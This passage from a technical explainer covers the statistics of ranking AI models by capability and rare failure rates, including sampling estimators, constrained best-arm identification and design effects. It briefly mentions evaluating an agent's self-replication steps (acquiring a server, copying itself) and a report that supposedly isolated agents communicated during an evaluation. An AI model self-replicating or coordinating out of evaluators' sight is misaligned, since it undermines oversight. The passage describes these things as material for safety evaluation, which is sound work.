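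A team might want such estimates because, in the same experiments, the order of two models depended on how many samples the researchers took. When Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave one answer per request, choosing the most likely word at each step, each gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of the requests and Qwen to 64 percent.

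An independent test gave much less encouraging results. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) tested Angell and colleagues' method on a very small story-writing model, using a prompt that the model continued with toxic text about 1.24 times in 100,000. They ran the method 40 times, with 14,336 samples each time. The estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7 in 100,000, three times the rate itself. Ordinary sampling with the same budget has a standard deviation of 2.9 in 100,000, so the method was less efficient in this test. The story model is very different from the safety-trained models the method was designed for, which may explain part of the result.

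Liu and colleagues propose a different method in which the model writes many answers in parallel. At set points, the program copies the partial answers that seem likely to end in failure, discards some of the others, and adjusts the weights to keep the estimate unbiased. On the same prompt, their best version was as precise as ordinary sampling with 2.2 times as many samples. A version that judged partial answers only by how toxic they already were did worse than ordinary sampling. Even with the best version, ranking models with failure rates of 1 and 2 in 100,000 would take about 1.4 million runs, compared with 3.1 million for ordinary sampling.

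Ranking also requires more accuracy than these methods have usually delivered. When one model fails twice as often as another, each estimate must be within a factor of 1.41 (the square root of 2) of the true rate to guarantee the right order, unless both estimates are wrong in the same direction. Liu and colleagues also compared the two methods on three harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, with 1,024 samples and five repetitions. Angell and colleagues' method was off by factors of 1.4, 1.8 and 2.3 on average, too low on two requests and too high on one. The weighted ensemble was off by factors of 1.2 to 1.3. Single estimates vary more than these averages.

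Both methods use the model's internal activations, so a team can't use them to compare models it can reach only through a provider's interface. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that methods that learn where to look for failures have few examples to learn from, because a failure with probability μ occurs on average only once in every 1/μ ordinary runs. An estimate for one prompt is also a poor estimate of a model's mean score. When Angell and colleagues reworded requests without trying to attack the model, the failure probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Phi-4, it rose from about one in a million to 19 percent in the most harmful of 25 rewordings.

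### Working up to the failure in stages

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that finds prompts that cause extremely long or repetitive output, using only the model's answers. It draws 1,000 random prompts, keeps the tenth that produced the longest answers, and generates 900 variations on them, keeping only variations whose answers are at least as long. It then repeats the selection from the new set. Each stage makes the prompts ten times rarer, so after three stages the method is exploring the most extreme thousandth.

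With 3,700 runs, RareTrap estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort writes 20,000 tokens or more on 3.4 prompts in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would have produced about one such answer in the same number of runs. The method works because answer length varies gradually, so an answer of 8,000 tokens is a sign that the search is getting closer. There may be no such signs for a failure that either happens or doesn't, such as deleting a user's files.

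RareTrap can give every model the same distribution of prompts, so it suits ranking better than estimates for single prompts do. On one shared distribution, the rate of very long answers ranged from 0.39 percent for Qwen3-14B to 100 percent for Phi-4-reasoning. These differences are so large that the order is hardly in doubt. But the method builds its prompts as 40-token strings from a small auxiliary model's vocabulary, and they are unlike anything most users would write. Changing the auxiliary model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude.

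The choice of prompts can also change how the models rank. On the shared distribution, GPT-OSS-20B gave very long answers to 1.8 percent of prompts and Mistral-7B to 9.0 percent. When each model received prompts built from its own vocabulary, the rates were 31 percent for GPT-OSS-20B and 1.9 percent for Mistral-7B. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. They also limit their claims about accuracy to the range of probabilities they could check by ordinary sampling.

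### Extrapolating to failures nobody has seen

Other methods use the trend among milder results to predict the rate of failures too rare to sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability, p, that each query produces the unwanted behaviour. They convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), take the ten highest scores, and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line predicts the highest probability in a much larger set of queries. This assumes that the extreme scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard form for the largest of many random values, and that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries.

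When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem is likely to appear, but choosing a model is harder. In a test close to that task, they used their forecasts to predict which of two Claude models would write the more effective attack prompts for a given amount of computing. They were right in 63 percent of 223 settings, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the model that won more often. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, they were right 79 percent of the time, still far below the 95 percent that a best-arm procedure guarantees.

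*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems with an older method, RoMA. RoMA makes small random changes to an input and records the system's confidence in its leading wrong answer each time. It relies on the stronger assumption that these confidences follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a transformation. If they do, their mean and standard deviation give the probability that a wrong answer's confidence crosses the failure threshold, even if none has done so in the tests.

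If two models' confidences are normally distributed and their failure rates are 0.1 and 0.2 percent, about 660 runs of each are enough to pick the safer one 95 percent of the time, compared with about 8,100 if the team counts failures. But this reduction depends entirely on the shape of the distribution's tail, far from most of the data. A 7 percent error in the standard deviation is enough to turn a rate of 0.1 percent into 0.2 percent. Levy and Perl report close agreement with exact calculations on networks of about 300 neurons, and acknowledge that normality doesn't hold everywhere. One of their examples is a language model reading text with random typing errors.

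There is no settled way to grade estimates of rare failure rates. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) considers probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion and proposes a scoring rule for judging how accurate an estimate is. A good score doesn't ensure a correct ranking, because two estimates that are each off by a factor of two, in opposite directions, can reverse the order of models whose true rates differ by almost a factor of four.

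Nazeri and colleagues avoid extrapolation. For one fixed prompt, they search the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and add up their exact probabilities. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the failure rate, provided the classifier that labels answers as harmful is right. A lower bound can help rank two models, though it can't show that either is safe. If the search shows that B fails at least 0.5 percent of the time on a prompt, and A has 2,995 clean runs on it, the team can conclude with 95 percent confidence that A is safer there. This works only if the search finds enough harmful answers to push B's lower bound above A's upper bound.

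### Testing a long task in pieces

Some dangerous tasks have several steps, such as an agent acquiring a server, copying itself there and starting the copy. An evaluator can test each step separately by setting up the situation in which that step begins. If an agent succeeds at each of four steps with probability p, it completes the whole task in one attempt with probability p⁴, which can be far too small to measure directly.

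Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* what an evaluator can conclude when an agent never succeeds. Suppose an agent fails all ten runs at each of a task's four steps. At 97.5 percent confidence, the worst case consistent with these results is a success rate of 8.8 percent at every step, since (1 − 0.088)⁴⁰ is 0.025. The chance of completing the task in one attempt is then at most 0.088⁴, or 6 in 100,000. The evaluator can therefore certify at most a 1 percent chance of any success in 166 complete attempts. Showing this by testing complete attempts directly would take about 61,000 attempts without a success, instead of 40 short runs.

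The certificate depends heavily on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If each failure sends it back to the beginning, the same 40 runs cover 169 tries at individual steps, or 185 with the help of a computer search. If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, the runs cover only 10 tries. For a million tries and a 1 in 10,000 risk, the certificate requires about 1,200 clean runs when failures erase all progress and 16 million when they erase none.

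It also requires that the agent can't skip a step or find another route, and that its chance of success at each step is never higher in deployment than in the test, whatever has happened before. The test doesn't check this. If success at every step depends on one hidden factor, such as whether the agent has found a particular tool, passing one step makes passing the next more likely. Two steps that each succeed 10 percent of the time could then both succeed 10 percent of the time, instead of the 1 percent expected if they were independent. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work in which estimates from separate steps were lower than the success rate on the whole task.

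The record of 40 failures comes from a published evaluation of two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Both failed every unguided run at every step, so both get the same certificate, which gives no reason to think either is safer.

Testing each step of a harmful task separately could help rank models that sometimes succeed at each step. Suppose one agent passes each of four steps 10 percent of the time and another passes each 11.9 percent of the time. Their chances of completing the whole task are then 1 and 2 in 10,000. About 370 runs per step for each agent, or 3,000 in all, would identify the safer agent 95 percent of the time. Counting successes on the complete task would take about 162,000 attempts. This reduction in runs is valid only if the steps are independent for both agents, because a hidden factor that links the steps for one of them could reverse their ranking.

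## Choosing the most capable model that is safe enough

Before deployment, a team usually wants the most capable model whose failure rate is below some limit. Statisticians call this problem constrained, or feasible, best-arm identification. Choosing on safety alone could select a model that refuses every request, and even the safest model may fail too often to deploy. In the constrained problem, each model has several unknown means: a mean capability score and a failure rate for each kind of harm. A model is feasible if all its failure rates are below their limits. The correct answer is the feasible model with the highest mean capability score, or "none" if no model is feasible.

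### Distance from the limit

The limit is a known number, so checking one model against it involves only one unknown mean. The hardest alternative world is one in which the model's failure rate sits exactly at the limit L. By the two-worlds argument, a test that is wrong at most 5 percent of the time in either direction needs at least

kl(δ, 1 − δ) / kl(p, L)

runs on average, where p is the true failure rate. For a model that fails 0.1 percent of the time and a limit of 0.5 percent, this is 2.65/0.0024, or about 1,100 runs. The same model needs about 8,600 runs if the limit is 0.2 percent, 28,000 if it is 0.15 percent, and 564,000 if it is 0.11 percent. A model exactly at the limit keeps the test running forever, just as a tie does.

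The number of runs needed therefore depends on a model's distance from the safety limit rather than on the gap between models. When rates are near 50 percent, showing that a model is a given distance below the limit takes a quarter as many runs as showing that it is that far below another model, because the limit is a fixed number with no sampling error. Showing that a model is unsafe also takes more runs the closer it is to the limit. If the limit is a 0.5 percent failure rate, it takes at least 206 runs for a model that fails 2 percent of the time and at least 28,000 for one that fails 0.6 percent of the time.

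A tolerance removes the cases in which testing would never end. *Active Learning with Safety Constraints* (Camilleri, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2022) allows the chosen option to be up to ε worse than the best safe one and up to ε over the safety limit L. A team that can't accept any excess can test against L − ε instead, but this rejects some models that are just within the limit.

### A clean record or a running test

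The zero-failure test for a 0.5 percent limit takes 598 clean runs, well below the 1,100 minimum, because it controls only one of the two possible mistakes. It passes an unsafe model at most 5 percent of the time, but it rejects a model with a 0.1 percent failure rate, a fifth of the limit, 45 percent of the time. Repeating the test after a failure would nearly double an unsafe model's chance of passing. A fixed test of about 1,830 runs that allows up to four failures passes the safe model 96 percent of the time and still rejects a model at the limit 95 percent of the time.

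An adaptive test lets a model recover from an early failure. Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection*, describe a bet against the hypothesis that the model is unsafe. In one version for a failure limit of 0.5 percent, the capital starts at 1, grows by a factor of 1.00402 with each clean run and shrinks to a fifth with each failure. The team certifies the model if the capital reaches 20. If the true failure rate is 0.5 percent or more, the chance of certifying the model is at most 5 percent, as with Khosravi and Huo's bets.

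Passing takes 747 runs with no failures, and each failure adds about 400. The model that fails 0.1 percent of the time eventually passes, after about 1,250 runs on average. The stake suits that rate, but with the same stake, the capital for a model that fails 0.3 percent of the time would tend to shrink, even though that model is also safe enough. A team that doesn't know the failure rate should therefore divide its money among several stakes. It also needs a second bet, or a cap on runs, to stop testing unsafe models.

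### Whichever test is cheaper

Drug researchers measure potency and toxicity in separate experiments, and AI evaluators often use one set of tasks for capability and another for harm. Earlier work on feasible arms had assumed that each trial reveals everything at once. Cai and Kandasamy (2025), in *Constrained Best Arm Identification with Tests for Feasibility*, let the procedure choose, at each step, a model and either its performance test or one of its N safety tests. For normal scores with variance 1, they prove that every δ-correct procedure needs on average at least

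2H × ln(1/(2.4δ))

tests. H adds up one term per model, and the term depends on why the model is or isn't the answer:

- A model that is more capable than the best safe one has to be unsafe, and only a safety test can exclude it. Its term is one over the squared distance by which it breaks its worst limit.
- A safe but less capable model can be excluded only on performance. Its term is one over its squared gap to the best safe model.
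- A model that is both unsafe and less capable contributes the smaller of these two terms.
- The best safe model has to pass every safety test, so its distances to all the limits count, plus its gap to the next-best safe model if there is one.

The smaller term is enough in the third case because that model would be the right choice only if its capability and its safety both differed from their true values. Evidence against either difference rules the model out.

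Suppose the five models in the running example have the failure rates below and the limit is 0.5 percent. The last column comes from applying the same reasoning to 0-or-1 scores with δ set to 5 percent.

| Model | Mean score | Failure rate | What the team has to show | Minimum runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 2% | A is unsafe | 206 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.1% | B is safe and better than C | 1,105 + 501 |
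| C | 0.60 | 0.1% | C is worse than B | 492 |
| D | 0.55 | 0.6% | D is worse than B | 125 |
| E | 0.50 | 5% | E is unsafe | 37 |

The total is about 2,470 runs, and certifying B as safe takes 45 percent of them. Like the other bounds that change one model at a time, this one is somewhat low. A team that settled every model's safety first would need at least 31,500 runs, nearly all of them on D, whose failure rate is just over the limit. D's safety doesn't matter, because B is more capable. A team that looked for the most capable model first would waste about 470 runs showing that A beats B before finding that it can't use A. If A and B were equally capable, the team would never reach the safety test.

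Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm avoids both problems. It keeps confidence intervals for every mean and concentrates on the contenders, the models that could still be the most capable. In each round it tests the performance of two of these, the leader and the challenger, as LUCB does. If either is not yet certified as safe, it also runs the safety test most likely to reveal a violation by that model. It drops a model once one of its failure rates is clearly over the limit, or once its performance is clearly below that of a model already certified as safe. It requires certification because a model that performs worse than an unsafe one could still be the best safe choice. When only one contender remains, the algorithm tests only its safety. If that model turns out to be unsafe, the next-best models become the contenders.

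As δ shrinks, the number of tests matches the lower bound up to constant and logarithmic factors. The constants are large, and the intervals come from Hoeffding's inequality, which makes them wider than necessary when failures are rare. Even with the intervals rescaled for 0-or-1 scores, certifying B would take about 2 million runs. The proof that the algorithm picks the right model only requires all the intervals to hold simultaneously, so a team can substitute better ones. A bet like the one above, run at the stricter error level the algorithm assigns to each test, would certify B in about 2,200 runs.

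### How the algorithm performed

Cai and Kandasamy compared their algorithm with four others on simulated problems with five arms, three constraints and δ at 10 percent. The table gives the number of samples each of the other four used, as a multiple of the number theirs used, averaged over ten repetitions.

| Problem | Safety first | Performance first | All tests on each pull | Elimination with all tests |
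|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the least capable arm is safe | 0.58 | 3.09 | 1.77 | 1.81 |
| All arms are safe | 3.13 | 0.84 | 1.98 | 4.75 |
| Mixed | 4.00 | 3.47 | 2.78 | 4.06 |

Each simple strategy uses the fewest samples on the problem that suits it. On the first problem, Cai and Kandasamy's algorithm used 1.7 times as many samples as testing safety first, though they call the shortfall slight. But their algorithm never does very badly, which matters to a team that doesn't know in advance which kind of problem it has. It also used the fewest samples in further simulations with up to 64 arms or 64 constraints.

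They also simulated a drug trial, using published results for four doses of an arthritis drug and a placebo. The 300 mg dose worked best, helping 53.7 percent of patients, but 61 percent had an adverse event, above the limit of 50 percent. Only the 150 mg dose, effective for 46.5 percent, met both that limit, by 3.5 points, and a 25 percent limit on infections, by 4.1 points. According to the formula for H, confirming that this dose meets the two limits accounts for about four fifths of the minimum number of tests, far more than excluding the other four options. The algorithm again needed the fewest samples. Testing performance first did so badly that the researchers left it off the chart. It probably did badly because it has to distinguish the 150 mg dose from the 75 mg dose, which was unsafe but only 0.4 points more effective.

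### When the test itself can do harm

All these procedures run unsafe models freely to learn that they are unsafe. In a sandbox the only cost is that of the runs, but in a live trial with real users or real accounts, every recorded failure is an actual harm. Showing that a model with a 0.1 percent failure rate is below a 0.2 percent limit would involve about nine such failures.

*Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints* (Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson, 2021) studies this stricter problem, known as safe exploration. Its example is a trial that compares several drugs whose maximum safe doses are unknown beforehand. The probability that every dose given is safe must be at least 1 − δ. The procedure starts each drug at a low dose known to be safe and raises the dose only as far as the data so far justify.

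In the simplest case, where benefit and harm both rise in proportion to the dose, the minimum number of samples for each rival drug is proportional to

(1 + r\*² + rᵢ²)/Δᵢ².

Here r is the benefit per unit of harm, for the best drug and for its rival, and Δ is the gap between their benefits at their highest safe doses. The 1 reflects the samples usually needed to compare two arms, and the other terms reflect the extra samples needed to find the dose at which each drug stops being safe. If both ratios are 1, the minimum number of samples is three times what it would be without those extra terms.

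For an AI agent, the dose might be the share of users it serves or the amount of money it may spend. The method depends on harm rising gradually with the dose, as Wang and colleagues assume. Permission to delete files may make a harmless agent harmful in one step, and a team could not predict this from earlier data, however much it had. The team therefore has to test such permissions in a sandbox first and admit only certified models to the live trial.

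### Several kinds of harm

A model may have to meet separate limits for, say, ten kinds of harm, and meeting one limit is weak evidence that it meets the others. In a simulated wireless network, Farzaneh and Simeone chose settings that kept one group's delays under its limit with 90 percent confidence, but the other group's delays exceeded their limit in 83 percent of trials.

Requiring a model to pass all ten tests doesn't increase the risk of approving an unsafe one. Farzaneh and Simeone prove this by noting that an unsafe model breaks at least one limit, and to be approved it must pass the test for that limit, which happens at most 5 percent of the time. If the team chose one model in advance, 598 clean runs per category are therefore still enough. With five candidates, any unsafe one could be wrongly approved, so the team divides the 5 percent among them, which raises the number to 919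 clean runs per category. Dividing it among all 50 combinations of model and category would take 1,379, more than this guarantee requires.

Testing more categories makes the team more likely to reject a safe model. A model that fails 0.1 percent of the time in each of ten independent categories passes all ten zero-failure tests in about one case in 400. With about 2,900 runs and up to eight failures allowed in each category, it passes all ten 97 percent of the time. Cai and Kandasamy do divide δ among all the models and tests, because their guarantee also covers discarding the best safe model, which a misleading result in any category could cause.

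Other ways to correct for the number of candidates can need fewer runs. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) uses Holm's method, which tests the candidate with the strongest evidence at δ/K, the next at δ/(K − 1), and so on, stopping at the first that fails. It certifies every candidate that an equal division would and sometimes more. With 24 language-model configurations, it raised the guaranteed score of the chosen one by 1.5 points out of 100. Pareto testing, which Farzaneh and Simeone describe, uses part of the data to rank the candidates by how likely they are to be safe, then tests them in that order on fresh data, each at the full 5 percent, until one fails. In the running example, ranking them by capability instead would certify nothing, because the test would stop at A.

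### A limit or a weighted score

Instead of setting limits, a team could subtract a weight times each model's failure rate from its mean score. The problem is then ordinary best-arm identification, but the answer depends on the weight, and enough extra capability can make up for any failure rate. A's completion rate is 5 percentage points higher than B's and its failure rate is 1.9 points higher, so A scores higher if one failure counts for less than about 2.6 completed tasks, and B scores higher if it counts for more.

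Weighting failures heavily also increases the number of runs needed. If one failure counts as much as 100 tasks, rare failures account for most of the variance in the score. Separating B from C then takes about 87,000 runs, even though they have the same failure rate and differ by 5 points in capability. By the same calculation, a team that instead sets a hard limit on the failure rate needs about 2,000 runs to compare the capability of B and C, plus 1,100 to certify that B meets the limit.

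The opposite weakness of a hard limit is that it treats all models below it as equally safe. A team using one would choose a model that fails 0.49 percent of the time over one that fails 0.01 percent of the time if the first scored a tenth of a point higher on capability. Farzaneh and Simeone's framework combines the two approaches by setting limits on the harms the team will not accept, then doing as well as possible on everything else among the models that pass. If the team can't agree on weights for the rest, it can use a procedure from *Constrained Pareto Set Identification with Bandit Feedback* (Kone, Kaufmann and Richert, 2025), which returns every model that meets the limits and isn't beaten on all counts by another model that meets them.

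The team also has to decide whether the limit applies to each model or to the whole service. *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints* (Das and Basu, 2024) studies policies that can divide their use among several arms. If only the average failure rate must stay at or below 0.5 percent, the team could send 21 percent of tasks to A and the rest to B, and complete 66 percent of tasks instead of 65, but users whose tasks went to A would face a failure rate four times the limit.

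## Runs that are not independent

The run counts so far assume that each run is an independent draw from the task distribution. Evaluators often depart from this because writing a new task takes work and rerunning an old one is easy. A team that wants 1,000 runs of a model may run 100 tasks ten times each. If the model has already failed a task nine times, a tenth failure adds little information, so these runs reveal less than 1,000 different tasks would. Dependence can also reduce the number of runs needed. When every model gets the same tasks, an unusually hard set lowers all their scores by similar amounts, so the differences between them barely change.

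### The design effect

Suppose a model's probability of success, p, depends on the task. The variance of its 0-or-1 scores is σ² = μ(1 − μ), where μ is the mean of p. This variance is the sum of the variance of p, which measures variation between tasks, and the mean of p(1 − p), which measures variation between repeated runs on the same task. The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of σ² that comes from variation between tasks, and it equals the correlation between two runs on the same task. It is 0 if all tasks are equally hard for the model and 1 if the model always gets the same result on the same task.

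A team that runs k tasks m times each has km runs but has sampled only k values of p. Averaging therefore divides the variation between tasks by k, and the variation between repeats by km. The variance of the average is

ρσ²/k + (1 − ρ)σ²/(km) = (σ²/km) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

With km independent runs, the variance would be σ²/km. Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect, and dividing the number of runs by it gives the equivalent number of independent runs. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so 1,000 runs are equivalent to about 182 independent ones. The average for model A in the running example then has a standard deviation of 3.4 points instead of 1.4.

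Adding repeats hardly helps. If the team ran each of the 100 tasks 100 times, its 10,000 runs would be equivalent to 198 independent ones, and no number of repeats could raise that figure above k/ρ, which is 200 here.

A stopping rule designed for independent runs would overstate the evidence in the 1,000 runs by a factor of 5.5. If two models were equally good and the team ran each one ten times on its own separate set of 100 tasks, a nominal 5 percent test would find a false difference about 40 percent of the time.

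The formula also applies to variants of one task, such as prompts made from one template, with m as the number of variants. Variants are usually less correlated than exact repeats, but the design effect can still be large when there are many of them. With 50 variants per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 5.9.

In August 2026 METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another during an evaluation, so even runs on different tasks can be dependent. In the worst case, all the runs in a test form one correlated group. If every pair of runs has a correlation of 0.01, then 10,000 runs provide about as much information as 99 independent runs.

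### Variation that repeats can reduce

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much the scores of AI agents that fix software bugs vary between repeated runs. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its next word. They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on the 500 tasks of the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between a configuration's highest and lowest scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

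The variation persisted at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most likely word. Tiny numerical differences in the computation can change one word, and the agent then continues from a different text. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the first 93 tokens were identical. The agent then searched a single file in one run and a whole directory in the other, and only the run that searched the directory fixed the bug.

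The standard deviation between full passes through the benchmark was typically 1.5 points. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at that level, detecting a 2-point difference with 80 percent probability and a 5 percent false-alarm rate takes about 9 full passes per agent, or 4,500 attempts. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 36 passes, or 18,000.

Because the 500 tasks are the same in every pass, these figures include only the variation between repeats. Devstral-2, a coding model, solved 63.5 percent of the tasks in one of the harnesses, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between passes. That implies an average p(1 − p) of about 0.06, compared with a total variance of 0.23, so ρ is about 0.74. Averaging ten passes reduces the standard deviation of its score on these 500 tasks from 1.1 points to 0.35. But the 500 tasks are themselves a sample of the bugs the agent might face. When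 the score is used to estimate the agent's mean score on all such bugs, its standard deviation is 2.15 points with one pass, 1.88 with ten and 1.85 with unlimited passes. Using the same 5,000 attempts as ten passes, but on 5,000 different tasks, would reduce it to 0.68.

Repeats are more informative for an agent with erratic results. DeepSWE-preview, another coding model, solved 34.4 percent of the tasks on average in the other harness. Given five attempts at a task, it succeeded at least once on 52.9 percent of them and every time on only 15.5 percent. Its ρ is nearer 0.5. (Both correlations are rough, since each rests on ten passes.)

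In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of an agent and a model 52 times each on the same task, improving a program that predicts flight delays. The score was the chance that the finished program would rank a late flight above an on-time one. Among runs that followed the task's rules, a typical pairing's scores had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the best and worst pairings' averages. When the researchers compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. They estimate that detecting the differences they observed between agents would take 39 to 113 runs of each agent.

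Even after 113 runs, a team would know only which agent is better at improving that program. It would have sampled one task, so it could not estimate the variation between tasks. Repeats also help a team that needs just one good program. Keeping the best rule-abiding result of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as the whole spread between pairings.

### Asking the same dangerous question again

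The distinction between tasks and repeats also affects safety tests. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) argues that safety benchmarks usually take too few answers per prompt. In a first experiment with 100 answers to each prompt, 5.5 percent of answers were failures at temperature zero and 7.6 percent at temperature one. Broadwater's design for comparing four models uses about 225 prompts from 45 risk categories, again with 100 answers to each prompt, at temperature zero.

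Repeating prompts is a good way to find which ones are dangerous. A prompt that produces a harmful answer 1 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of looking safe after three answers, but only a 37 percent chance after 100.

Broadwater treats every answer as an independent trial. This is reasonable for a single prompt, because each answer is a new sample from the same model. The assumption fails if an evaluator pools the answers to estimate a failure rate for prompts in general. With 22,500 independent answers, an estimate of 5.5 percent would have a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the estimate is only as precise as one from about 446 independent answers, and its standard deviation is 1.1 points. The correlation may be higher at temperature zero, where a model tends to repeat the same answer.

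Broadwater concludes that shallow testing substantially underestimates the risk. It does underestimate how many prompts can ever produce a failure, but one answer per prompt gives an unbiased estimate of the average failure rate. A team that ranks models by that rate learns more from running new prompts than from repeating old ones.

A test record with no failures is especially misleading when it comes from repeated prompts. Suppose a team asks 30 prompts 100 times each and sees no failures in the 3,000 answers. The rule of three puts the failure rate below 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But if each prompt either always or never triggers the failure, the team has made only 30 independent observations and can rule out only rates above 9.5 percent.

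### When all models answer the same questions

Variation between tasks makes repeats uninformative, but it matters much less when models are compared on the same tasks. Zouhar and colleagues write a model's score on a task as the sum of the model's quality, the task's difficulty and random noise. Subtracting one model's score from another's on the same task cancels the difficulty and leaves the difference in quality plus noise.

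Suppose one model answers 80 percent of questions correctly and another 78 percent, and exactly one of them is right on 10 percent of the questions.

| | Weaker model right | Weaker model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model right | 74% | 6% |
| Stronger model wrong | 4% | 16% |

The models score the same on 90 percent of questions, and those questions don't show which model is better. The difference between their scores is +1 on 6 percent of questions and −1 on 4 percent, so its average is 0.02 and its variance is 0.10 − 0.02² = 0.0996. If the models answered separate sets of questions, the variance of the difference would be the sum of their own variances, 0.16 + 0.1716 = 0.3316, which is 3.3 times as large.

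The number of runs falls by the same factor. To limit the chance of picking the weaker model to 5 percent, each model needs about 2,240 questions with separate sets, or about 675 with a shared set. By the two-worlds argument, a procedure that isn't given the gap needs at least about 8,800 runs with separate sets, or about 2,600 with a shared set.

How much sharing questions reduces the variance depends on how often the models disagree. Models that answered independently would disagree on 33 percent of the questions, so sharing questions would not reduce the variance. Two versions of the same model might disagree on only 3 percent, which would cut the variance by a factor of 11. Models with complementary strengths could disagree on up to 42 percent. At that level, sharing questions would raise the variance by 27 percent, because questions that are hard for one model are easy for the other.

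For five models the gain can rescue a test that is otherwise too small. With scores near 50 percent, 1,750 runs per model and four rivals 2 points behind, a team using independent runs picks the wrong model about 30 percent of the time. If all five models answer the same 1,750 questions, and each pair disagrees on 15 percent of them, the risk falls to about 5 percent. With independent runs, reaching that level would take about 5,800 runs per model. (The earlier figure of 10,955 is higher because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which is conservative.)

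Questions can still be correlated when every model answers the same ones. One model may be better than another at law in general, so a hundred law questions give the team less information about overall ability than a hundred questions from different subjects. The design effect then applies to the differences between models. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined the nine adjacent pairs among the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions. Even with paired comparisons, the benchmark was too small to resolve four of the nine pairs at a 5 percent false-alarm rate and 80 percent power. When Kotawala accounted for the grouping of questions by subject, the number of unresolved pairs rose to six.

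### Synchronized Successive Rejects

When an adaptive procedure picks one model at a time, the models have soon answered different sets of questions. Zouhar and colleagues correct for this by fitting their three-term formula to the scores so far, using it to fill in the missing scores, and averaging every model over the same questions. An evaluator can then ask the most informative questions first without penalizing models that stopped early. But the correction relies on each question being equally hard for every model.

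Successive Rejects avoids the problem because every model still in the test has had the same number of runs. According to *Rethinking Successive Rejects Algorithms* (2026), the only design choice left in such a procedure is the "clock", meaning how many runs each surviving model should have had by each elimination.

Lyu, Nejma and colleagues (2026) added paired comparisons in *Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs*. Their method, Synchronized Successive Rejects (SySRs), gives all the remaining models the same questions. In the running example, the five models would answer one set of questions, the best four would answer a second, and so on down to two finalists, which would have answered all the same questions. The method has no settings to tune, and its proven guarantee improves as the models' answers become more alike.

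On 15 standard benchmarks, SySRs had the lowest average error rate of the methods Lyu and colleagues compared. It also had the smallest worst-case budget for reliably finding the best model, and they report that it can cut this budget by a factor of three. SySRs still works with a fixed budget, so its error probability depends on gaps the team doesn't know. A team can expect fewer mistakes than with separate questions, but it can't guarantee a 5 percent error rate in advance.

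### The best model on a fixed benchmark

Many evaluations draw their tasks from a fixed list. If a model never answers the same question twice, the sampling is without replacement. After n of N questions, the variance of its average as an estimate of its score on the full list is roughly 1 − n/N times what independent draws would give. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, model A's average over the first 500 has a standard deviation of 1.4 points as an estimate of its full benchmark score, and 2.0 points as an estimate of its mean score on all tasks of that kind. After all 1,000 questions, the benchmark score is exact, but the estimate of the mean score on all such tasks still has a standard deviation of 1.4 points.

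The best model on a benchmark may therefore not be the best in general. The two models that answer 80 and 78 percent of questions correctly disagree on 10 percent of them, and the weaker one scores higher on about 7 percent of randomly drawn 500-question benchmarks. Even a perfect procedure would pick the weaker model on such a benchmark, however many more samples it took. With 12,000 independently drawn questions, a 2-point gap would almost never reverse.

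Even a complete pass through the benchmark gives a model's exact score only if the model always gets the same result on each question. For the coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, one pass left an uncertainty of about 1.5 points in the score.

In *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2025) applied UCB-E to fixed benchmarks. The candidates are models or prompts, and each run uses a random question that the chosen candidate hasn't yet answered. They report finding the top candidate with 5 to 15 percent of the evaluations a full test would take.

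These savings are measured, and the proven guarantee is far weaker. In the published bound, the error probability is at most

2Tm × exp(−(T − m)/(18H₁)),

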